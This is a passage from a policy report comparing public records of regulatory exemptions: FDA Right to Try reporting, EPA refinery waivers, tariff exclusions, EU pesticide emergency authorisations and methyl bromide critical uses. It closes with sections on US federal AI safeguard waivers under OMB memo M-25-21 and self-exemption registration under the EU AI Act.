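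Readers therefore cannot tell who supplied the drugs, how many people took them or whether any were harmed. They also cannot be sure how many different drugs there were. The three rows add up to 21, but a company must report again for each year in which it supplies a drug, so one drug may appear in several rows. Nor can readers tell from the last column whether the FDA reviewed an application without using the outcomes or had no application to review.

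When the FDA wrote the reporting rule, it said that publishing the summary would make people more aware that investigational drugs were available. The table omits drug names, so it can hardly do that. Cost doesn't explain the omission, since the agency already has the details and estimated that the reports would cost companies about $5,300 a year in total.

Other information never reaches the FDA. Commenters asked it to require the names of certifying doctors, because companies or patients might pressure those doctors. They also asked it to require results for every patient and to make companies look actively for harms. The FDA declined each request, mostly because Congress had not asked for the information or because the agency saw no need for it. Companies do not have to report refusals either. They must still report suspected reactions to a drug under the ordinary safety rules for drugs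 in trials, so the FDA knows more about harms than the annual summaries alone would suggest.

Without published patient numbers, political claims about the Act are hard to check. President Trump, who signed it, said in May 2026 that it had "saved thousands of lives". The White House gave FactCheck.org no evidence for this, and the FDA did not respond to a request for the number of patients. In 2024 the agency also declined to tell KFF Health News how many requests it had received or approved. Specialists think Trump's claim is wildly exaggerated, and they are very probably right given how few drugs are involved. The public table is not enough to prove this, but the FDA could establish how many patients were treated by adding up figures it already holds.

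### Patient privacy

Vehicle and drone exemptions name companies, but an entry for a medical exemption can reveal that a particular person is dying. The Goldwater Institute, which campaigned for Right to Try, told FactCheck.org that it could not track use of the law because of patient privacy laws.

The risk of identifying a patient depends on how much detail an entry contains. The FDA's rule includes a sample report in which one breast cancer patient receives five doses of an invented drug and suffers a hip fracture and joint pain. A neighbour might identify her from that, but strangers could not. She would be much easier to identify if she had a disease that affects 50 people in the country, or if the report named her hospital.

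A national total of patients poses no privacy risk, and neither does a list of the drugs supplied, unless only a handful of people use a drug. For rare diseases, the FDA could combine several years or publish "fewer than ten" instead of an exact number. Privacy is therefore a good reason to keep case files closed, but not to publish only three columns of drug counts.

Companies' commercial interests also keep names out of the record. *30 Percent of Drugs Used in Expanded Access Programs are Later Approved* (Mezher, 2017) describes a study by FDA staff of the 408 drugs that doctors had requested for single patients over five years. The agency had approved 122 of them, or 30%, by September 2015. Six of the ten most-requested drugs won approval, but the study named none of the ten, for confidentiality reasons. Patients' privacy could not explain that omission, because the most-requested drugs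 have many users.

### Do reported harms endanger a drug's approval?

Companies worry that a death under expanded access could hurt a drug's chances of approval. These patients are often sicker than people in trials and take other medicines, so it can be hard to tell whether the drug caused the death. Some manufacturers told the GAO that they feared a clinical hold, an FDA order that stops all testing in people. This fear gives companies a reason to refuse patients, and the reason would be stronger if investors could read public reports of such deaths.

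Holds appear to be very rare. Among almost 11,000 requests over ten years, FDA staff found two cases in which harms under expanded access led to a hold on a company's drug. The FDA lifted both holds, and development continued. The same researchers searched legal databases and found no product liability suits over injuries from expanded access.

The researchers worked for the FDA, whose conduct they were studying, but a hold is a definite event and easy to count. A more serious limit is that companies may have kept the number of holds low by refusing the riskiest patients. The study also could not show whether harms that led to no hold had still made FDA reviewers more doubtful about a drug. FDA officials told the GAO that they had used safety data from expanded access in only a few approval decisions, and that they took the patients' condition into account. The GAO found the FDA's explanations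 to companies vague and recommended clearer ones, and the FDA agreed. Citeline's *Expanded Access Data Can Support Approval Decisions, US FDA Says* reports that FDA officials have since encouraged companies to see compassionate use as an opportunity to strengthen their case for approval.

Right to Try indirectly tests how much the fear matters. The law limits the FDA's use of bad outcomes and protects companies from lawsuits, so companies should have started using it in large numbers if these worries had been the main obstacle. They do not seem to have done so. In a survey of 238 community oncologists cited by FactCheck.org, 46% had tried to use expanded access and 14% had tried to use Right to Try. New single-patient applications for expanded access rose from 1,777 in 2019 to 2,288 in 2023.

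Right to Try could have displaced the FDA's compassionate use program but apparently did not, at least on a large scale. The FDA granted permission quickly and almost always, so companies gained little by avoiding it. Bypassing the agency was also a risk for companies that wanted it to approve their drugs later. Right to Try did nothing about drug shortages or the cost of handling requests, which may matter more to companies than the need for FDA permission.

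### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 the FDA announced in the Federal Register that it had finished revising its main guidance on expanded access, which dated from 2016 and 2017. It issued another revision, *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use*, in April 2026. But in June 2026, the newest public data FactCheck.org could find were from fiscal year 2023 for expanded access and 2024 for Right to Try.

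In 2025 the FDA released more than 200 letters in which it had declined to approve drugs for sale, and it promised to publish future letters promptly. BioSpace's *FDA Drops Another Cache of Heavily Redacted Rejection Letters* reports that many of the released letters were heavily redacted. The public can now read some of the FDA's reasons for keeping a drug off the market, but not its reasons for refusing the same drug to a single patient.

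Right to Try may soon cover more treatments. An April 2026 executive order, *Accelerating Medical Treatments for Serious Mental Illness*, directed the FDA and the Drug Enforcement Administration to give patients a way to get psychedelic drugs, including ibogaine compounds, under the Act. Access is still limited to drugs that have completed a Phase 1 trial. Days after the order, the FDA had only just allowed a Phase 1 study of one ibogaine derivative to begin, according to Baker Donelson.

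In June 2026, Representative Andy Biggs and Senator Ron Johnson introduced bills to create a similar route for individualised treatments (Rossmann, 2026, *Biggs Introduces Right to Try Bill*). People with severely debilitating diseases could use it, as well as those with life-threatening ones. If each treatment is made for one person, counting treatments also counts patients, which the current table doesn't do. But naming the treatment and the disease could then identify the patient, so the FDA would have a much better reason than it has now to publish only totals.

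## Four exemption programmes with different degrees of openness

No government has assigned exemption registries at random, so the closest substitute for an experiment is to compare programmes that publish different amounts of information. Two of the four programmes below, on biofuel and tariffs, concern economic or environmental rules. A bad grant there costs competitors or the treasury money but doesn't put an unsafe product into use. The other two cover pesticides banned by the European Union and a toxic fumigant that damages the ozone layer.

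### Small refineries and biofuel

US law requires refiners to blend biofuel such as corn ethanol into petrol and diesel, or buy credits from companies that do. A refinery that processes no more than 75,000 barrels of crude oil a day can ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to exempt it for a year because of "disproportionate economic hardship", which Congress did not define. The size limit applies to the refinery, not its owner, and EPA's *August 3, 2026 Decisions on Petitions for RFS Small Refinery Exemptions* (2026) notes that large multinational companies own many small refineries.

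For years, outsiders had no official way to find out who held an exemption. Argus Media reports that even a 2011 list of candidate refineries was redacted. When senators asked for details in 2018, EPA replied that it treated petitioners' names and its own decisions as confidential business information, according to Biodiesel Magazine's *EPA provides data on 2016, 2017 RFS waivers in letter to Grassley*. A listed company had to tell its investors about an exemption only if the company considered the effect material.

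Renshaw and Prentice (2018) revealed one of these secret grants in *EPA gives giant refiner a 'hardship' waiver from regulation*. EPA had exempted the three smallest of Andeavor's ten refineries, although the company had made about $1.5 billion in profit the year before. Within hours of the report, the price of ethanol credits fell by six cents to 38 cents. Brokers said Andeavor had sold some 100 million credits in the preceding weeks. Secrecy therefore gave exemption holders a trading advantage, because they could sell spare credits before other traders knew that supply had grown.

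The grant may have been justified. A federal appeals court had ruled in 2017 that EPA's test was too strict, because a hardship need not threaten a refinery's existence. The statute also does not specify whether the owner's profits count. But EPA had published neither the grant nor its reasons, so outsiders could not judge whether the grant was justified.

In April 2019 EPA announced that it would start naming recipients of exemptions. *EPA Stalls Biofuel Waiver Transparency Plan after White House Blowback* (Renshaw, Prentice and Pamuk, 2019) reported that the agency soon suspended the plan after objections from the White House and parts of the oil industry. Refiners feared that being named would hurt their image and competitive position. This supports the last step of the five-step argument for deterrence, that companies expect exposure to harm them. However, they responded by resisting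 publication rather than giving up the exemptions.

EPA changed the rule in July 2022. Under eCFR's *Availability of information; confidentiality of information*, a company can no longer keep secret its name, the refinery's location, the period covered, or how far EPA granted the request and on what terms. EPA's *RFS Small Refinery Exemptions* page now gives these details, but only for petitions submitted since the new rule appeared. Readers still cannot see why a refinery got an exemption. EPA puts its analysis of each refinery, including the Energy Department's scores, in appendices that it withholds because it has not yet ruled on the companies' confidentiality claims.

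### Did naming the refineries change the grants?

The number of exemptions has swung widely, as these totals show.

| Petitions | Granted, fully or partly | Denied |
|---|---|---|
| For 2013–2015 | 23 | 18 |
| For 2016–2018 | 85 | 8 |
| For 2019–2021, as first decided | 0 | 65 |
| Decided from August 2025 to August 2026 | 186 | 33 |

The first three rows come from GAO's *Renewable Fuel Standard* (2022). The last row adds up four batches of EPA decisions. EPA granted 140 of 175 petitions in August 2025 (EPA, 2025) and 14 more that November (Tamborrino, 2025, *EPA issues decisions on 16 small refinery exemption requests*). It granted three of six on August 3, 2026. It granted another 29 on August 31 (Biomass Magazine, *EPA issues decisions on 34 SRE petitions*). The volume in that last batch was nearly 1.8 billion gallons, according to Law360's *EPA Grants 29 Small Refiners Renewable Fuel Exemptions*.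 Another 12 petitions in the four batches were ineligible, for example because the refinery was too large.

EPA granted 91% of the eligible petitions it decided for 2016–2018, when the names were secret, and 85% in the latest period, after it had begun publishing the names. Publication did not make exemptions rare. It may have deterred some weak applications, but the totals cannot show whether it did, and other causes explain the changes better.

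Politics is one factor in how many exemptions EPA granted. EPA decided the typical petition for 2015 in October 2016 and the typical petition for 2016 in about May 2017, so the first jump in grants coincided with a change of president. EPA issued the blanket denials in 2022, under the next president, and resumed grants in 2025, after another change. Congress had also pressed EPA for more generous treatment in 2015 and 2016, and the 2017 court ruling pushed the same way. In 2024 a different appeals court overturned the 2022 denials, partly because EPA had not shown that each refinery could recover its costs through higher fuel prices. Some petitions in the table's last row are probably ones that EPA had refused before that ruling.

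GAO found that EPA had no written policies for deciding petitions, so its decisions "appear ad hoc", but it did not find that EPA had favoured particular companies. For 2018, the Energy Department recommended ten full exemptions and 21 partial ones, but EPA granted 31 full exemptions. Renshaw and Kelly (2019), in *EPA granted full biofuel waivers to refineries despite Energy*, had already reported this difference, based on an internal memo. For 2019, the Energy Department recommended 27 full exemptions and four partial ones, but EPA refused every petition.

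The Energy Department's scoring was also hard to follow. Its manual had no guidance for three measures that together determined half of each recommendation. Representatives of 11 refineries told GAO they could not work out why they received their scores, and GAO's auditors could not consistently understand the scores either. Published scores would have been little use to outsiders if auditors with the internal files could not consistently understand them.

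GAO also called the 2011 study behind the scoring critically flawed because it had no comparison group of large refineries. EPA told GAO that it would stop using the scores, but since August 2025, after losing in court, it has used them as the main basis for its decisions. EPA has promised to work with the Energy Department to clarify one disputed measure.

Delays also caused harm. EPA missed its 90-day deadline in 190 of 214 decisions. One refinery bought credits in case EPA refused its petition, then received its exemption ten business days before the credits expired and lost $16 million on them. EPA now says it intends to time its announcements so that refineries and everyone else get market information at the same time. That would address the trading advantage even if nobody uses the register to challenge a grant.

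### Tariff exclusions on a public docket

The US government calls a tariff exemption an exclusion. In July 2018 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods and let companies ask it to exclude individual products. GAO's *U.S.-China Trade* (2021) counts about 53,000 requests by 2020, of which USTR denied 87%. The exclusions saved importers about $14 billion.

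USTR's tariff exemption programme was much more open than the exemption programme for refineries. Anyone could read the requests online and comment on them, and USTR announced its grants in the Federal Register. USTR also stated that it would consider whether the product was available outside China, whether the tariff would cause severe economic harm, and whether the product mattered to China's industrial strategy. But no single factor was essential, which left officials a lot of discretion.

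*The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether political connections affected the outcomes of exemption requests. It matched 7,015 requests from listed companies to donations their political committees made in the 2016 election cycle. The tariffs came two years later and nobody expected them at the time, so the companies are very unlikely to have donated to escape them. The paper then estimated how donations and lobbying changed a request's chance of success, controlling for the stated criteria and for differences between companies and industries.

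The average chance of approval was 14.6%. A one-standard-deviation increase in donations to Republicans, who held the presidency, raised it by 3.94 percentage points, while the same increase in donations to Democrats lowered it by 3.40 points. Lobbying raised it by 2.15 points. The researchers estimate that without political connections, USTR would have approved about 928 of these requests instead of 1,022. That difference understates the distortion, because requests rejected for political reasons offset some of those approved for political reasons.

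The effect of lobbying could be innocent, since lobbyists may give officials useful information about a product. It is harder to see how donating to Democrats would make a company's request less informative. The researchers also checked whether the administration was protecting particular states, industries or jobs. The results for donations held up, but the effect of lobbying was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for the number of jobs at the company.

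Companies choose whether to donate, so some unmeasured difference between Republican and Democratic donors could still explain part of the pattern. Companies that gave to President Trump's inauguration did no better than others, which does not fit a simple explanation of payment for favours. The sample leaves out private companies, and the researchers note in a summary for the Cato Institute that their findings concern a single administration. Despite these limits, the study provides the best statistical evidence of favouritism in any of the four programmes.

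The favouritism happened even though the requests were public, and investors seem to have known about it. Companies' share prices rose when they won exclusions, but rose less for those with the right political connections, presumably because investors already expected them to win. Fotak and his co-authors conclude that the sale of political favours "can take place in the open".

Publication helped the researchers detect the pattern, because they needed the applicants' names to match requests to donations. Nobody could have done the same with EPA's official record of refineries before 2022. But the study appeared in a journal in 2025, more than four years after USTR's last exclusion decision in August 2020. By then, USTR had declined to extend three quarters of the exclusions. A study that late could have done little to deter officials from granting favours in 2019.

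The public record also included little of USTR's reasoning. GAO examined 16 case files and found that officials had handled multiple requests from the same company inconsistently. One file had no documents explaining the final decision. As with the refineries, the weakest part of the record was the explanation of how the evidence led to the decision.

### Was the steel and aluminium process cleaner?

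The Commerce Department ran a separate process for granting exemptions from steel and aluminium tariffs. It also posted requests and objections online, and an inspector general oversaw the process. When Fotak and colleagues repeated their analysis on 14,671 of these requests, they found no link between political spending and approval. They attribute this to the greater oversight and transparency.

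That may be right, but the two processes differed in other ways. Commerce approved almost 89% of the requests in this sample, so most companies did not need a favour. American steelmakers could object to a request, and an objection sharply reduced its chance of success. Political influence might therefore have worked through the objectors, whose donations the study did not examine.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Decisions on Exclusions from Section 232 Tariffs Were Not Transparent* (2021) examined 115 exclusion requests that had met objections. In 67 of them, officials had not documented how they decided whether American producers could supply the metal. In 66 cases, the objector said it had relevant confidential information but gave no public summary of it, and Commerce refused all 66 requests. One company had to pay more than $40 million in tariffs on tinplate although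 it was still testing whether the objector's product was good enough.

Officials also changed the stated reasons in some published decisions without telling anyone. A registry that officials can silently overwrite is poor evidence of what they decided at the time, so each entry should keep its earlier versions.

Some influence on decisions was never recorded in the docket. *Certain Communications by Department Officials Suggest Improper Influence* (2019), an October alert from the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, warned about behind-the-scenes contacts. Shalal, reporting on the alert for Reuters, describes an unofficial appeals process and more than 100 meetings and phone calls with interested parties that officials had not fully documented. The department had also changed its internal criteria after talking to a company that objected to an earlier decision. This doesn't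 prove that any particular exclusion was corrupt, but it does mean that the absence of a link to donations is weak evidence that the process was clean.

### Emergency authorisations of banned pesticides

EU countries normally may not authorise a pesticide unless the EU has approved its active ingredient. Article 53 of the EU's pesticide law, Regulation 1107/2009, lets a national government make an exception for up to 120 days if a danger to crops cannot be contained by any other reasonable means. The government does not need EU permission, but it must immediately inform the European Commission and the other member states. The Commission can ask the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to review the case, and can order the government to stop or not to repeat the authorisation.

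The Commission lists these authorisations in a public database, with the country, product, crop and dates, so anyone can see when a government authorises the same use year after year. The public usually learns of an authorisation only after the government has granted it.

The best-known cases involve neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides that harm bees. In 2018 the EU banned three of them from all outdoor use, but several governments kept authorising them, especially to coat sugar beet seeds. The campaign group Pesticide Action Network Europe counted 236 emergency authorisations of banned substances from 2019 through 2022, almost half of them for neonicotinoids. The 120-day limit did little to prevent this, because farmers sow beet once a year and governments could issue a new authorisation for each sowing.

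Repeated emergency authorisations are not necessarily an abuse, because aphids carry viruses that can ruin a beet crop, as French growers found in 2020, and the danger returns every spring. In 2021 EFSA reviewed 17 authorisations of neonicotinoids for sugar beet and considered all of them justified, because there were no alternatives or pests might become resistant to them. An earlier EFSA review was less favourable to some governments, and in 2020 the Commission barred Lithuania and Romania from repeating certain authorisations. Critics made the more basic objection that farmers plant coated seeds before they know whether the pest will arrive, so the treatment is a routine precaution rather than a response to an emergency.

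The EU Court of Justice settled part of the dispute on January 19, 2023, in case C-162/21. A beekeeper, a Belgian environmental group and Pesticide Action Network Europe had challenged authorisations that Belgium issued in 2018. The court ruled that a government cannot use Article 53 to allow pesticide-treated seeds that an EU regulation expressly prohibits. Within days, France dropped its plan to allow neonicotinoids on sugar beet for another season.

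The ruling removed the governments' power to grant this kind of exemption, regardless of how good Belgium's evidence was, though it left more room for argument about substances whose approval had simply lapsed. The challengers needed to know which authorisations existed, and they needed a court that would hear them. The ruling came more than four years after the Belgian decisions, long after the seeds had been planted.

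### Methyl bromide under the Montreal Protocol

Methyl bromide is a gas that kills insects, weeds and fungi in soil and stored food. It also destroys ozone, so the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, required developed countries to end ordinary use by 2005 and developing countries by 2015. The treaty's members can still allow a "critical use", such as fumigating strawberry fields, for a stated number of tonnes.

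A government that wants an exemption for methyl bromide must show that losing the chemical would significantly disrupt a market and that users have no technically and economically feasible alternative. It must also show that it is trying to reduce emissions and develop substitutes. A committee of technical specialists examines the request and recommends a quantity, which can be lower than the government asked for. All the treaty's members then decide. The committee's reports are public, so other governments and campaigners can see both the request and the recommendation before the members decide. The final quantities are also public.

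Governments could not agree on the first round of exemptions, for 2005, at their regular meeting, largely because the United States asked for so much. They held an extraordinary meeting in March 2004, and the United States eventually got about 9,500 tonnes for 2005, more than a third of what it had used in 1991. For 2016 it got about 235 tonnes, a fall of more than 97%, and it has not asked for a critical-use exemption for any later year. By the early 2020s only a few countries still applied, for a total of tens of tonnes.

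Yearly review probably contributed to this decline, because applicants had to explain each time why the substitutes still did not work. But the substitutes were also improving, growers learned to use other fumigants, and methyl bromide became scarcer as production fell. The treaty's members had also agreed in advance that use should end, which is not true of refinery exemptions or tariff exclusions. Tonnage measures dependence on the exemption but not abuse of it, because a government could in principle exaggerate its need every year while the total shrank.

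The world still uses methyl bromide despite the fall in critical uses. The treaty separately exempts the gas when exporters and inspectors use it to keep pests from crossing borders. That category has no cap and no yearly international review of each use, and it accounts for roughly 10,000 tonnes a year. Most of this use predates the phase-out, so not all of it has shifted from restricted uses, but a user who can fit a treatment into the category avoids the strict procedure.

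International review also had limited legal force inside the United States. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued EPA for allowing more methyl bromide than the treaty members' decisions permitted. A federal appeals court ruled in 2006 that those decisions were not law that American courts could enforce. The pressure on the United States came mainly from having to submit a new request to the other governments.

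### The four programmes compared

| | Small refineries | China tariff exclusions | EU emergency pesticides | Methyl bromide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Names secret at first, public for petitions since July 2022; evidence still withheld | Requests, comments and decisions public; reasoning thin | Public database, usually after the decision | Expert assessments and quantities public every year |
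| Stated criteria | Undefined "hardship" | Several factors, none essential | Danger with no other reasonable remedy | Market disruption and no feasible alternative |
| Cap | Refinery size, but no limit on total exemptions | None | None on the number of authorisations | Tonnes for each use |
| Expiry | One year | 12 to 27 months | 120 days, but often repeated | Usually one year, with a new review |
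| Outside review | Energy Department, courts and GAO | Other agencies; GAO afterwards | Commission and EFSA if they choose; courts | Technical committee and all treaty members before the decision |
| Outcome | Approval swung from none to almost all | Approval linked to political donations | Repeated use of banned substances until the court intervened | Steep fall in exempted quantities |

The methyl bromide programme has the best record. It combines a precise test, a cap on quantity, a short term and expert review before each decision. Its cap is more effective than the one in US vehicle exemptions, which applies to each manufacturer separately and does not shrink over time. Short terms seem to achieve little on their own, since EU pesticide authorisations have the shortest terms of all and governments repeatedly renewed them. Publication does not explain the difference in records, since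 three of the programmes published individual decisions throughout the period in question and had very different results.

Four cases cannot show which of these features matters. The methyl bromide programme has all the promising ones, so its success could be due to the cap, the experts, the yearly vote or any combination. It might also be due to none of them, because governments that had already agreed to give up the chemical were willing to accept strict rules, and that willingness would have reduced their requests under looser rules too.

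The outcomes in the last row are also of different kinds. Researchers tested the tariff programme for political favouritism, but nobody has tested the methyl bromide or EU pesticide programmes in the same way. Openness also distorts the comparison, because outsiders can find abuse only where they have records to search. If EPA had favoured politically connected refineries in 2017, secrecy would have made its programme look cleaner than USTR's.

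## Public records of AI exceptions in US agencies and the European Union

Two public records of exceptions to AI safety rules already have a basis in law or policy. US federal agencies must publish the waivers they grant for their own AI systems. Companies that sell AI in the European Union must register any system in a high-risk field that they have decided is not high-risk. In both cases, the party that wants the exception also decides whether to grant it. Outside readers therefore matter more for these records than for those of NHTSA and the FAA, which judge requests from other parties.

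### How a US agency waives a safeguard

The US rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025 under the number M-25-21. The memorandum covers AI that agencies use themselves, including products they buy. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects rights or safety, such as a decision about housing, credit or medical care. It can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision.

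Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to apply seven safeguards to these systems:

1. Test the system before deployment.
2. Assess its likely impact, with a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop it.
3. Monitor it for faults and harm.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
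7. Let users and the public send feedback, where appropriate.

An agency must stop using a high-impact AI system that lacks required safeguards unless its chief AI officer waives them. The officer must find in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system, that a safeguard would increase overall risks to safety or rights or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". A hospital might rely on the safety ground if taking a working alarm system offline for tests would endanger patients. The operational ground leaves more room for judgement because almost any safeguard takes time.

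The chief AI officer cannot delegate the decision to grant a waiver. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, with the evidence for it, and confirm every year that the waiver is still valid. OMB does not have to approve the waiver, so in practice the agency decides whether to exempt itself.

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to post a summary of each waiver, with its justification, by the April deadline. If an agency keeps a system secret, it must still publish how many such systems have waivers and how many safeguards it waived for each. The Defense Department need not list its AI systems, but it must publish its waivers, except those for national security systems, which the memorandum does not cover. An agency with no waivers must say so publicly, so readers don't have to guess what a missing entry means.

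A waiver is only one of several ways to avoid the safeguards, and the others take less work.

| Way out | What the agency must do | What the public can expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver | Written finding by the chief AI officer, report to OMB, yearly confirmation | Summary and justification |
| Finding that a system in a presumed high-impact category is not high-impact | Written explanation to the chief AI officer, which OMB can request | A changed label in the agency's inventory |
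| Pilot | Certificate from the chief AI officer, limited scale and duration | The word "pilot" in the inventory |
| Return to development, or retirement | Stop using the system | A changed stage in the inventory |

M-25-21 also requires agencies to publish a summary and justification for each finding in the second row. OMB's later instructions explain how to publish these only for waivers. They include a multiple-choice question on whether a system is high-impact, but don't ask for the reasons behind the answer. An agency that wants to avoid attention therefore has some incentive to relabel a system as not high-impact instead of waiving a safeguard.

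### What agencies had published by April 2026

After the deadline, the government technology news site FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and checked their inventories, the annual lists of AI uses that most agencies must publish. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that most agencies did not mention waivers in their entries. The Energy Department was one of the few that did. Its entry for a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons learned states that the chief AI officer had waived the independent review and reported the waiver to OMB.

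This waiver is strange because the department classed the tool as not high-impact, so the safeguards did not apply and the tool needed no waiver. The department may have been cautious, or it may have changed the label after granting the waiver. The statement that FedScoop quotes also gives no reason for skipping the review.

Other agencies changed how they listed their systems. The Energy Department removed the high-impact label from two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and EPA did the same for an AI system that manages records. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) moved four high-impact systems back to development or retired them. It answered the questions on safeguards for the 90 high-impact systems it kept in use, some of which help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. The State Department retired a system it had listed as a pilot. The Labor Department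 said it had paused or discontinued every system that did not meet the standards, and listed only one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information.

The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had neither updated their inventories nor answered FedScoop. Homeland Security uses Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph people and check their identities against a database. The department had been working under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Still, agencies had had a year's notice, and the Biden administration had introduced similar safeguards in March 2024.

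### Were agencies avoiding the safeguards?

An agency that removes a system's high-impact label may be avoiding both the safeguards and the publicity of a waiver, which would be displacement, or it may be correcting a label that was wrong from the start. An agency that stops using a system may be doing what the memorandum requires.

The VA's changes look most like compliance. It kept the high-impact label on 90 deployed systems and withdrew four, whereas an agency trying to avoid the rules would probably have relabelled far more. But the evidence that the 90 systems meet the requirements is the VA's own answers, mostly to multiple-choice questions. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, told FedScoop that the VA's 2025 inventory had less detail on risk management than its 2024 inventory.

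A correction could plausibly explain the change for at least one of the Oak Ridge products. OMB's instructions list drafting documents, summarising reports and writing code among the routine uses that agencies may report collectively, and an office assistant such as Copilot for Microsoft 365 mostly does such work. Copilot Studio is harder to judge because staff can use it to build their own AI tools, and the risk depends on what they build. The Energy Department did not respond to FedScoop. EPA said only that it was confirming the status of its systems, so outsiders cannot tell whether the earlier or the current label on its records system is wrong.

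Some agencies appear to have used high-impact systems that lacked some required safeguards and had no waiver. EPA's one deployed high-impact system did not yet meet all the requirements. NASA told FedScoop that its single high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that monitoring procedures were unfinished and that nobody had completed the independent review. The Energy Department waived the independent review at Los Alamos, but FedScoop reports no waiver at NASA. If OMB knew of such gaps and let the systems run, it was exercising enforcement discretion, which would not appear in any list of waivers.

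The government-wide figures do not point to mass relabelling. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counts about 3,600 AI uses in the combined inventory for 2025, of which 12% were high-impact. The equivalent share in 2024 was about 16%, under somewhat different criteria, but the number of such uses rose from roughly 340 to 430 because the total grew so much. NASA reported 425 uses, up from 18, mainly because it began to include research projects. Without NASA, the high-impact share for 2025 would be nearly 14%.

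The more doubtful cases are 110 uses that belong to a presumed high-impact category but that agencies judged not to be high-impact. There is about one of these for every four uses labelled high-impact. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who analysed the inventory, told FedScoop that many agencies justified this judgment by stating that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. She considers that test extremely narrow. Friedler thinks it confuses some officials and gives others a loophole, because AI often informs a person who then decides, and it can be hard to tell how much the AI contributed. She would instead ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

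OMB could find out how many of the 110 findings are sound, since it can request the written explanation for each one. Outsiders would have to compare a system's entries from year to year, but not every agency keeps the identification numbers that make this possible, and OMB lets agencies delete the column of numbers from the public version.

These results date from April 2026, and agencies may revise their inventories at any time, so some gaps may have closed since. The yearly confirmation of waivers offers another check. If the Los Alamos waiver disappears from a later inventory, readers should be able to find out whether the laboratory completed the review, stopped using the tool or concluded that it never needed a waiver.

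### How a company exempts itself under the AI Act

EU law leaves a similar judgement to companies. The AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is meant for one of the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, must then meet requirements such as those on risk management, data quality and human oversight. Article 6(3) exempts the provider from these requirements if the system poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions. Recruitment software might meet these conditions as follows.

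| Condition | Possible example |
|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Finding duplicate applications |
| It improves the result of finished human work | Correcting the grammar in a recruiter's interview notes |
| It detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment | Flagging that a recruiter has departed from their usual practice |
| It prepares for an assessment | Translating applications before a recruiter reads them |

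Halm, a hypothetical company, sells the software that finds duplicates. It documents why it considers the task narrow and procedural, registers the software, and puts it on sale without needing any authority's approval.

Suppose Halm later adds a feature that predicts how well each applicant would perform and ranks them. The software would then be profiling people, which always rules out the exemption, as the law firm William Fry explains in *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. Having a recruiter make the final choice would not be enough to keep the exemption. Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, says recruitment software can be high-risk even if it only supports a human decision.

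Halm could not solve the problem by splitting the ranking tool into small programs that each do one narrow task. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that the exemption does not cover parts of a larger system whose combined output materially influences a decision about a person. This reading comes from the European Commission's nonbinding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on May 19. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

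### The proposal to end registration

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required Halm to register its duplicate finder in a public EU database. On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed removing this duty in a package of changes called the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). Halm would still have had to write its assessment and show it to a national authority on request, but the public would have had no record of the exemption.

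Industry largely welcomed the idea, according to *A view from Brussels*, a commentary from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A small company would no longer have to fill in a public form for software that it had assessed as posing no significant risk, and it would already have done the important work by writing the assessment. Industry complained more about delays to guidance and technical standards than about registration. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that more than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause in the high-risk rules, largely because of these delays.

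Digital rights groups replied that an authority can request an assessment only if it knows that the company has exempted itself. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight other organisations, including Amnesty International, makes this argument and calls the proposed deletion one of the most dangerous parts of the package. The objection is a good one because, without a register, an authority would depend on complaints, press reports or its own market searches to find Halm. A company with a weak case for exemption would also have little reason to draw attention to itself.

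The European Parliament and the national governments restored registration when they agreed on the package on May 7, 2026. The Parliament approved the final text on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, and the governments followed on June 29, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology law. The text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* and entered into force three days later.

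### What remains in a public entry

The compromise kept the entry, but the new law deletes two of the nine items that a self-exempted provider had to submit: a short summary of why the system is not high-risk, and the EU countries where it is available. Under the remaining items in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, Halm must still give its name and contact details, the product's trade name and intended purpose, the condition it relies on, and whether the product is still on the market.

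Halm's entry might therefore state that its software "helps recruiters manage applications" and performs a narrow procedural task. That description would fit both the duplicate finder and a tool that quietly moves some applicants to the bottom of the list. Under the old rules, Halm would also have had to summarise its reasons. Halm might have written that the software compares names and email addresses, flags matches and never scores anyone. If that were false, a rival, customer or former employee could recognise it. Under the deterrence model, registration lets outsiders examine the exemption, but abuse is harder to recognise without the developer's reasons.

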